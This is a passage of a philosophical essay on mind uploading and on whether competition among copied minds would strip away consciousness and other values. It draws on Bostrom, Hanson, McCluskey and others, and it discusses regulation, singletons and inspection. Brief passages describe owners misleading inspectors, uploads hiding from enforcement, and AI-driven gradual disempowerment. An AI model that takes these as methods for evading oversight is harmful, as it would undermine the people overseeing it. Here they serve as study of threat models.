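Few people would want to end up there, which is a reason to doubt the sum. After a hundred doublings, each remaining feature would have grown about 10³⁰-fold, and it is hard to imagine what that much friendship would be or why anyone would want it. Agar's lottery example suggests a measure on which each extra amount adds less value. Suppose an amount a of a feature is worth a/(1 + a). The original amount is then worth a half, twice as much is worth two-thirds, and no amount is worth more than 1. The starting total is 500,000. The first trade raises it to 666,666, and after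 19 trades it is about 999,979. The twentieth trade would lower it slightly, because the remaining features can gain almost no more value.

At the other extreme, a life might need every one of its features to have any value. Its value would then be the product of the amounts of its million features, so losing one feature in the first trade would reduce that value to zero, however much the others grow.

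| How value depends on the features | Trades worth accepting |
|---|---|
| Add up the amounts | 999,998 |
| Add them up, but each feature's worth levels off | 19 |
| Every feature is essential | 0 |

The trade is the same in every row. Before accepting it even once, a person needs some idea of how the things she values depend on each other, and most of us have never had to work that out.

### Whether value is fragile

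Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, thinks that a few features are essential and many others are not. *Value is Fragile* (2009) argues that losing any one of several parts of human value would make the whole future worthless. One is our dislike of repetition. A mind with every human value except this one might find a single excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might care about the feelings of making a discovery or helping a friend, but not about whether it had really done so. Yudkowsky also imagines agents that don't value subjective experience and make real discoveries that nobody enjoys, though he isn't sure such agents are possible. *In Praise of Boredom* lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most important human qualities.

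He is writing about minds powerful enough to shape the whole future. A single upload who never got bored might just be odd. But if his picture also applies to a single life, each of McCluskey's trades becomes a small gamble. Suppose that three of the million features are essential, and that a woman doesn't know which three and gives features up at random. Most trades would take away only a little, but losing any one of the three would ruin everything. The chance that she has lost at least one of them is about 0.3 per cent after 1,000 trades and 27 per cent after 100,000.

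Joe Carlsmith examines the claim in his essay *An even deeper atheism* and finds no airtight argument for it. He cites Katja Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's examples are rather specific ways for values to be slightly different. The closest he knows of to a general argument concerns extreme optimisation. A slightly wrong measure of value may work well in familiar situations, but someone who searches a vast range of possibilities for the highest score will probably find one where the score no longer matches the real value. Repeated doubling could create the same problem. A woman's list of her million features might describe her present life well but be a terrible guide to a life in which some of them are a billion times stronger.

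Carlsmith also points out that people disagree about which features are essential. Some of his friends would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with blissful experiences that had no contact with reality. If every slight change in a person's values were a disaster, reading a book or falling in love could be one too. So the possibility that value is fragile gives a person little reason to refuse every edit, but more reason to refuse edits to the few things they suspect everything else depends on. Losing those might also be permanent because, as Yudkowsky notes, a person whose values are gone would have no desire left to restore them.

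### The self-torturer

Even a person who knows she must stop somewhere can find it hard to justify stopping at any particular trade. *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes a man with the same difficulty. He wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may advance the dial by one setting for $10,000, but he can never turn it back. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each advance looks like free money. At setting 1,000 he has $10 million and is in such pain that he would gladly return it all to have the device switched off.

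The usual solution is for the man to choose a stopping point in advance, perhaps setting 300, and keep to it. But when he reaches 300, moving to 301 would feel the same and earn him another $10,000, and people normally revise a plan when they see a better option. Quinn thought that a reasonable plan remains binding if the person making it correctly anticipated all the facts. The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that the man should expect to regret abandoning the plan, because it is his best protection against continuing until the pain is unbearable.

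Stephen White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, accepts that planning is good practical advice but denies that it solves the puzzle. Suppose the man never makes a plan, assumes that he will stop in time, and ends up at 1,000. He has broken no plan, yet he has clearly gone wrong. White proposes to judge his choices by the plans he could reasonably have adopted at the start, whether or not he adopted one. By that standard, an upload who made 900,000 trades without a plan could be acting irrationally.

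Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, argue that the man's mistake lies in his whole series of choices. Living a fairly comfortable life is a vague project, like writing a good book. An author can skip any one hour of typing and still finish the book, but can't skip them all. Similarly, the man can act irrationally overall even though no single turn of the dial is irrational. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, replies that this doesn't justify their revision of standard decision theory, and that the revision would be unwarranted if vague projects were only instances of the paradox of the heap. On either view, the man still has to stop before the pain gets too bad.

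Some defenders of standard decision theory think he has overlooked a real harm. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy suggest letting him try the settings many times and describe each one. If he calls one setting "moderately painful" 3.7 per cent of the time and the next 4 per cent of the time, that is evidence that the next is slightly worse. An upload could do something similar by running her stored versions and comparing how they describe their lives.

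Tenenbaum and Raffman answer with an example about smoking. If each cigarette slightly damages the lungs, a smoker can in principle weigh the growing damage and find a point at which to stop. But if each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing a cancerous mutation, the smoker faces the same choice at the hundredth cigarette as at the first.

Edits to an upload could damage her gradually or carry a small risk of ending her consciousness outright. If they wear away her sense of humour, she can compare herself with an older version and stop when the change is too great. But if each edit has a one-in-100,000 chance of ending her consciousness, there is no gradual damage to detect, and after 100,000 edits the chance that one of them has done so is about 63 per cent. She would do better to set a limit on the total risk and divide it among the edits. A lifetime limit of 1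 per cent would allow about 1,000 such edits.

Unlike Quinn's man, an upload who edits herself can go back by restoring a stored version, though she would lose her memories of everything since. But an edit might alter her ability to keep to a plan, which the electric current doesn't do to him. If she made herself more flexible at work, perhaps because her rivals had, she might no longer take her old stopping point seriously.

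### When there may be no fact to discover

The wager assumes that an upload either is conscious or isn't. If consciousness has borderline cases, a person might have to decide about an upload that is neither definitely conscious nor definitely unconscious. Robert Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, considers a similar problem about survival. A man called Alpha is about to enter a machine, and somebody called Omega will come out. It will be neither definitely true nor definitely false that they are the same person. Alpha cares only about himself. A broker offers to take $100 from him now and pay Omega thousands later. If Alpha refuses, he will spend the money on a party. Williams assigns these values to the outcomes:

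| | Omega is Alpha | Omega is somebody else |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 100 | −100 |
| Have the party | 10 | −90 |

If Alpha had a 50 per cent chance of surviving, investing would have an expected value of 0 and the party would have an expected value of −40, so he should invest. But when his survival is indeterminate, he has no probabilities for weighting the columns.

If Alpha always refused such offers, he would be treating indeterminate survival exactly like death, and if he always accepted them, exactly like survival. He could also invest only when the payment was large enough, which in effect treats indeterminacy as a probability or a degree of truth. On Williams's view, Alpha may instead settle the question arbitrarily, and could reasonably choose differently if he faced the same decision afresh. *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* adds that an arbitrary choice, once made, limits later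 choices.

Applied to uploading, this would allow a woman either to accept or to refuse a borderline upload. But if she accepted because she had decided to count the upload as conscious, she couldn't then refuse to pay for its pain relief on the grounds that it felt nothing. Williams warns that indeterminacy may call for different responses in different cases, so his answer about survival may not apply to consciousness. It is also hard to imagine tossing a coin to decide whether to regard a procedure as one's own death.

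Even a perfect upload, and not only a half-replaced brain, might be a borderline case. The philosopher Jonathan Birch (2022) argues that if consciousness is a physical property that we can identify only by investigation, our concept of it may not settle which property we mean. It could be something distinctive about mammalian neurons, or a more general kind of functioning that many other creatures share. Birch is writing about animals, but a perfect upload would have the functioning without the neurons. Whether it was conscious could therefore be indeterminate, and waiting for better neuroscience would not help anyone decide.

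In *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, Dung discusses an argument that consciousness can't have the moral importance we give it if it is sometimes indeterminate whether a creature is conscious. If that argument worked, fear of losing consciousness in an upload might be misplaced. But a man can care deeply about keeping his hair even though baldness has borderline cases. Likewise, a woman who values being conscious could consider life as a borderline conscious upload worse than a definitely conscious life, and refuse to upload if she had many good years left in her own body.

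## Competition among uploads and rules to preserve what matters

An upload who distrusts an edit to her mind can refuse it, but she can't stop others from accepting it. If the edited uploads work for less money and spend their earnings on copying themselves, they could soon outnumber her by thousands to one. Consciousness can disappear from a population this way even if everyone who has it keeps it for life, because those without it multiply faster.

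### Bostrom's two futures

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes two ways this could happen while civilisation kept growing richer and more complex. In one, uploads learn to divide their minds into modules and plug in modules from elsewhere. Someone who does her accounts once a month rents a professional arithmetic module and stops maintaining her own. Others hire language modules to express their thoughts, and eventually executive modules to run their personal lives. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and so earn more, which makes minds more alike. Uploads who insist on doing their own thinking, like people who knit their own cardigans, gradually lose ground to rivals whom Bostrom calls mindless outsourcers. The result could be a society with structures more intricate than anything today but no conscious beings to benefit from its wealth.

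Bostrom doesn't claim that this will happen. Modules might work well only with others tailored to them, in which case the most efficient package could be about the size of a human mind. But he sees no strong reason to expect that. Minds like ours may be the best design only when the parts are neurons, which nobody can copy at will or connect to another person's brain at high bandwidth.

In the other scenario, all work and no fun, the uploads stay conscious but spend all their time on drab, repetitive tasks, perhaps "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Jokes, friendship and sport may have helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but they might not help uploads. Some apparently useless behaviour might last as a costly signal. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is fit enough to grow and carry it, and a poem may do something similar for a poet. But an upload who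 could let a lender or a possible partner inspect her code would have less need to signal her qualities through poetry.

Human population growth is limited today partly because few people try to leave as many descendants as possible. Bostrom points out that a man with that goal would spend his time donating to sperm banks. Human reproduction is also slow, since a child takes about fifteen years to mature, whereas a copy of an adult upload is an adult at once. If uploads copied themselves freely, their numbers could grow faster than any economy, and average income would fall until few could afford another copy. Settling space would not solve the problem, because even a civilisation expanding in every direction at the speed of light would gain resources only at a rate that grows with the square of time, while an unchecked population can keep doubling.

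Bostrom calls agents "eudaemonic" if they do the things that make life worth living, and he distinguishes two senses in which more efficient agents could outcompete them. Eudaemonic agents could own a shrinking share of the world's resources, or they could lose what they have and die out. If conscious uploads own all of a 100-unit economy today and 1 per cent of a 20,000-unit economy later, they are twice as rich even though their share has fallen from 100 to 1 per cent. Bostrom is therefore willing to live alongside efficient agents that enlarge the total. Apart from extinction, he fears that such agents would reach the universe's unclaimed matter and energy first and use them up, leaving far less for anyone who could enjoy them.

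### An economy of copies

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) explains how wages could collapse even if most uploads refused to copy themselves. Hanson imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't mind whether more people like her exist. Contract lawyers earn $500 a day, but she thinks life would be worth living on $20 a day, including the cost of her hardware. She will therefore agree to be copied, and the copy can borrow money for a new brain and body and repay it from wages. She will agree to further copies for the same reason, so lawyers keep entering the profession until the wage approaches $20. A few people like her are enough to cause this, and a large share of contract lawyers will then be copies of one person. In a passage from *The Age of Em* that Econlib quotes, Hanson predicts that wages will fall to near the full cost of the hardware that runs an upload.

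This process would favour people with unusual values. Lenders would look for capable uploads who were content to work for very little. Someone who dreaded deletion would turn down a venture that would probably leave her copy without money or hardware. A rival who thought deletion no worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much might accept. Hanson expects the rival's values to spread, and uploads to stop spending on "frills" that don't raise long-term productivity. He thinks children would be a poor investment by this standard because adult copies can work immediately.

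Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* describes one reason why uploads who accepted deletion would be so productive. People's output varies enormously with tiredness, distraction and boredom. A company could save an upload's state at its best moment, perhaps at ten in the morning after a good night's sleep, then start a copy from that state for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Every worker would be rested and, if the original upload was conscious, presumably conscious too, but none would have any time off.

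The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander fears that an em economy would remove people's humanity bit by bit. His *Book Review* (2016) of *The Age of Em* describes an imaginary company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its workers with robots, its inventor with a search program and its chief executive with another program. Banks that exist only to increase their own value replace shareholders who wanted yachts. The batteries, which once powered a car that took a child to soccer practice, now power trucks that carry raw materials. Each change raises profits, and in the end the economy keeps growing with nobody in it. Alexander calls this the Ascended Economy, a version of an idea from the writer Nick Land, and regards the em economy as an early stage of it.

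Alexander expects changes to ems to begin with what psychiatrists can already do. Hanson suggests that ems might suppress their sexual desires to save time, and Alexander replies that a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil would do that today. Engineers could apply a simulated stimulant to one region of an em's brain so that the worker's mind never drifted. An employer might control a worker's reward centres directly. Alexander isn't sure what it would mean for such ems to be conscious, since "they're not doing anything interesting with the consciousness".

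That last step is weak. A surgeon absorbed in a six-hour operation isn't daydreaming either, but she is conscious. The changes would remove many things people value, so they are a good example of piecemeal loss, but a mind that can think only about contracts may still feel something.

Hanson answers in *Alexander on Age of Em* that Alexander underestimates how useful human habits are. Workers who take breaks get more done. A wandering mind can notice hidden problems and opportunities, and people who focus on their immediate tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships. These habits helped our ancestors compete, so Hanson thinks it makes more sense to repair and reuse them than to throw them out. He adds that Alexander, who writes long essays on top of a demanding full-time job, is the sort of person employers in an em economy would want to copy.

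This is a reasonable defence of the first ems, but Hanson offers no assurances about the long term. Even in the early years, a company that could replace a tired worker with a rested copy might have little reason to give anyone a break. A commenter on Hanson's post raised another problem: companies would switch to an em that did the same work with 10 per cent less processing power, and researchers who earned royalties on such ems would have a strong incentive to look for further savings.

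Kaj Sotala's essay *Technology will destroy human nature* describes an experiment that shows how fast selection can strip down a replicator. In 1967 the biologist Sol Spiegelman put a strand of viral RNA in a dish with everything it needed to copy itself, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. The strands no longer had to make protein coats, and those that copied themselves fastest came to dominate. After 74 generations the original 4,500 bases had shrunk to 220, an average loss of about 4 per cent per generation. Sotala thinks human nature could be stripped down in the same way. But uploads, unlike RNA, could foresee where they were heading and agree on rules.

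### Why a single step is easier to guard

In McCluskey's Case A, even selfish people have a reason to protect X. If everyone knows which edit ends consciousness, a woman who wants to go on enjoying her life would not make that edit to herself for any pay rise, because she would no longer be conscious to enjoy the money. In Case B, the same woman gains from almost every trade, and so do her competitors. A rule for Case A therefore has to restrain only people who don't care about X or who would remove it from somebody else, while a rule for Case B has to restrain nearly everyone, including its supporters.

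Case A can still go wrong if a few people don't value consciousness, because they may make unconscious copies of themselves that out-reproduce everyone else. McCluskey compares such copies to luxury goods that the majority doesn't appreciate, and he finds them hard to object to as long as they don't become especially powerful. If people split into tribes that each had a different X, he would expect one tribe to dominate unless the tribes coordinated to stop evolution.

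Even if everyone valued X, some people might use X-less ems as workers. McCluskey regards this mostly as ordinary automation, and sees no large problem if the owners keep full control and people can live without wages. He is more concerned about X-less ems that leave to colonise other galaxies, where nothing obvious would limit their numbers. Someone might send them to hold a few galaxies until she could fill them with genuine copies of herself. If she died or lost control first, the X-less ems might keep everyone else out.

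McCluskey is less worried by Bostrom's all-work-and-no-fun scenario, because he thinks designers could make minds that enjoy work without losing much of what he values. Someone who values idleness would disagree. The work might also end once uploads had turned all the nearby matter into computers and sent out their probes, and they could then devote their remaining resources to fun. McCluskey sees two main obstacles. The instructions for valuing fun take up a little storage, and even a tiny disadvantage can matter over enough rounds of copying. Hostile neighbours could also force everyone to keep working on defence.

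### How long a response can wait

McCluskey suggests that a global agreement could tolerate some violations. Punishing drunk drivers has worked better than outlawing alcohol, he notes, and perhaps ems that break the rules could control 1 or 2 per cent of the universe before anyone suppressed them. Whether this is safe depends on how fast they spread. Suppose the ratio of altered ems to unaltered ones grows by a factor r each generation. At a 1 per cent share the ratio is 1 to 99, so the altered ems will make up half the population after

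ln 99 / ln r

generations. The table also gives the time that a single altered em in a population of a trillion would take to reach the 1 per cent limit.

| Growth factor r | Generations from one em in a trillion to 1% | Generations from 1% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 2,315 | 462 |
| 2 | 33 | 7 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 |

If a generation lasts a month, an edit with a 1 per cent advantage takes more than 38 years to spread from the limit to half the population, while one with a tenfold advantage takes two months. Hanson thinks the em economy might eventually double every day. If generations also lasted a day, the 38 years would shrink to 15 months. But an em running a thousand times as fast as a human brain would experience those 15 months as more than 1,200 years, so it would have plenty of time to respond.

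Losing X at uploading would be much more urgent than losing it through later edits, because every upload would lack X and would be competing with biological humans. Uploads that doubled every month would multiply 512-fold in the nine months a couple needs to produce one baby. McCluskey doesn't expect anyone to be able to stop them after they reach 1 per cent of the human population, so governments would need draconian enforcement fairly early. The arithmetic supports this view, and also his patience about later edits, provided that those edits bring only small advantages.

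Ten edits worth 1 per cent each would cut the 462 generations to 46 for an em that had all ten, and piecemeal loss could involve a million edits. Falling wages could also displace ordinary ems faster than differences in growth would. Suppose an ordinary em costs $100 a day to run and an edited one costs $90, which is the saving that Hanson's commenter described. If ems live close to subsistence and competition pushes wages down to $90, every ordinary em loses $10 a day. Those without savings would have to accept the edit, find a subsidy or stop running, perhaps long before the edited ems had multiplied enough to replace them.

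The calculation also assumes that X costs something. If the abilities an em needs for its work bring consciousness at no extra cost, ems without it have no advantage, and a 1 per cent share stays at about 1 per cent. Under integrated information theory, the cost would be whatever extra a company had to pay for hardware wired like a brain.

### Bans, taxes and a single highest power

Bostrom thinks a society can protect eudaemonic agents only by preventing their more efficient rivals from arising or by changing the conditions that make those rivals successful. Copying errors are easy to prevent, because a computer can check a copy against the original before running it. But new combinations of modules may have effects that nobody predicted, and people can change as they learn and mature. Some people alive today would happily copy themselves and outsource everything. To prevent all such changes,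 a society might have to ban experiments and stay the same forever, which Bostrom thinks would be undesirable in itself.

He prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise the minds we value. In the example above, a tax of $10 a day on edited ems would cancel their advantage, but employers could still use them for any job where they saved more than $10 a day. But bigger savings would require a bigger tax, which would give people more reason to hide their edits.

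Bostrom doubts that a free market would protect eudaemonic agents without such a policy. More efficient agents might rob them or persuade governments to pass unfair laws. Eudaemonic agents might also change their values over time or have offspring with different ones. Finally, even if a million people all wanted conscious beings to exist in the distant future, each would know that her own contribution made almost no difference, and so would spend her money on something else.

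A tax in one country would not be enough either, because a rival country that cared only about productivity would grow faster. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world order with a single highest decision-making power, could control evolution for long. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a moral code that everyone helped to enforce. He imagines that without one, there could be a long conflict in which some eudaemonic agents join the winning side and make sure it can never abandon them. But that alliance would itself be a kind of singleton, and conflict would be a wasteful way to create one. Sotala thinks a singleton might work but expects all such efforts to fail.

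McCluskey asks what people could achieve with a weak singleton or none. His main hopeful example is the agreement on CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Efforts to limit carbon emissions, nuclear proliferation and steroids in sport have had less conclusive results. Success seems to require broad agreement about what is valuable and how to measure it, and detecting and punishing violations must take few resources compared with what violators stand to gain. A known one-step loss could resemble the CFC case, since officials would have to ban only one change. Piecemeal loss looks more like the steroids case, because they would have to keep adding to a long list of banned edits.

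Inspecting uploads would be hard in either case. McCluskey thinks an authority would need access to almost any software, and would have to understand it well enough that its owner couldn't mislead inspectors about its shortcuts. Since nobody has a test for consciousness, inspectors might settle for checking that each em matched a registered version that people had agreed to trust. Comparing the files would be easy, but this rule would forbid harmless edits along with dangerous ones, and inspectors would still have to find the unregistered ems. McCluskey also considers leaving a planet unregulated and checking only the information that leaves it, but the record of computer security makes him doubt that anyone could guarantee those checks would work.

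Stopping people from uploading would be a different task. The hardware would probably be specialised and fairly easy to regulate at first, but McCluskey expects that people could eventually make it with their own 3D printers. Voters might ask for a ban and be satisfied with an unenforced one. Governments that failed to stop the first uploads could try to destroy the em cities, but the ems would soon think much faster than their attackers.

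Hanson opposes bans for other reasons. He argues that one country's ban would only delay uploading until another country developed it, and that even a world government might miss uploads hidden with cryptography. Computers would become cheaper during the delay, which would make the eventual change more sudden and give the earliest uploads a larger lead. If governments have to act, he would prefer that they tax uploads and compensate people who lose their wages, because total wealth would grow enough to make almost everyone better off.

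If uploads aren't conscious, biological people could still collect the compensation, but nobody would benefit from being an upload. McCluskey sees no good reason to restrict uploading because he expects the first uploads to have X. The difficulty for anyone less confident is that strict early enforcement matters most if uploading itself ends consciousness, and in that case the uploads would still behave normally and tell everyone that the enforcement was unnecessary.

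### Whether competition has to strip value away

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that natural selection favours patience rather than selfishness. Someone who wants to fill the future with happy people has the same reason to gather resources now as someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself. In finance, more patient investors eventually accumulate much of the wealth. Christiano thinks evolution has produced selfish creatures because animals don't plan far ahead and can't pass on their values reliably, but machines might be able to do both. He also suspects that altruists with only 1 per cent of the world's resources would create most of its value, since few others would be trying to do so.

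Shulman makes a similar argument about space. He compares a civilisation that wants to create rich, happy lives with one that wants only to expand. Both send out self-replicating probes, but the first civilisation's probes also carry instructions to create good lives once there is nowhere left to expand. The extra data might slow them by one part in a trillion, which would leave them about a hundredth of a light-year behind their rivals after 10 billion light-years. The expansion of the universe puts all but a finite number of galaxies out of reach, so this handicap matters less than it would if space were endless. Hanson agreed but commented that the strategy takes a lot of foresight and self-control.

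This largely answers McCluskey's worry about the resources needed to store instructions to value fun. It doesn't help with a value that people can't postpone. A woman who wants her descendants to enjoy music in a billion years can leave a short instruction, but if she wants to be conscious herself the whole time, she has to keep using resources for it. The instruction could also change before it is carried out. Agents who don't care what their successors value can redesign them faster, because they don't have to check that the successors' values stay the same. Christiano accepts that values could shift during a transition to machine intelligence. He expected people to handle the problem, by which he meant a probability above 50 per cent but not as high as 90 per cent.

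In a 2025 talk, Carlsmith describes competitors he calls locusts, which can't be beaten by imitation. They might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, and someone who wants to live in the first galaxy can't copy them without destroying it. She also can't negotiate a truce, because locusts value burning resources for its own sake. A commenter on the talk estimates that there is about an 80 per cent chance that defenders have the advantage in space, and that leaving locusts alone would lose perhaps 20 per cent of the future's expected value.

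Much of the recent work on this subject is about AI systems replacing people rather than about uploads. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that institutions serve human needs partly because they depend on human participation, so people could lose their influence without any machine trying to seize power. It adds that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop this. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the political scientist Allan Dafoe's term "value erosion" for a similar process, but acknowledges that peaceful competition has so far lowered prices and favoured true ideas. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), writers on gradual disempowerment also expect AI-generated material to transform culture and effective AI-run bureaucracies to replace democratic participation. X-less ems could displace people in all of these ways. But these arguments establish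 only the direction of the incentives, and whether a society has time to react depends on their strength.

Competition can also create things we value. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, a talk from December 2025, Millidge points out that plankton compete fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean yet remain very diverse. When one species becomes common, others do well by specialising against it. He argues that human kindness and anger at cheats also came from harsh competition, because groups that cooperate defeat individuals who don't. But cooperation helps competitors only under certain conditions, such as roughly equal power, repeated dealings and limits on how much each agent can calculate. Uploads that could merge, or read each other's minds perfectly, might not need anything like trust.

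Millidge's argument gives some reason to expect friendship, or something like it, to survive among competing uploads. It gives less reason to expect consciousness to survive, because two unconscious uploads could cooperate just as well as two conscious ones.

Competition might also stop early. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of work by the philosopher William MacAskill, lists developments that could fix much of the future within our lifetimes, including immortal beings, lasting self-modification, and institutions enforced by machines with general intelligence. In the full paper, *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century. Hanson replies in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that dominated Earth for a very long time would face competition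 from aliens in roughly a billion years.

A singleton that banned every edit except those on an approved list would stop competition from eliminating the features its founders wanted to protect. But if the founders had left out a feature that mattered, or had approved a kind of upload that was never conscious, the same enforcement would make their mistake very hard to correct, and the mistake could do enormous harm over a billion years.
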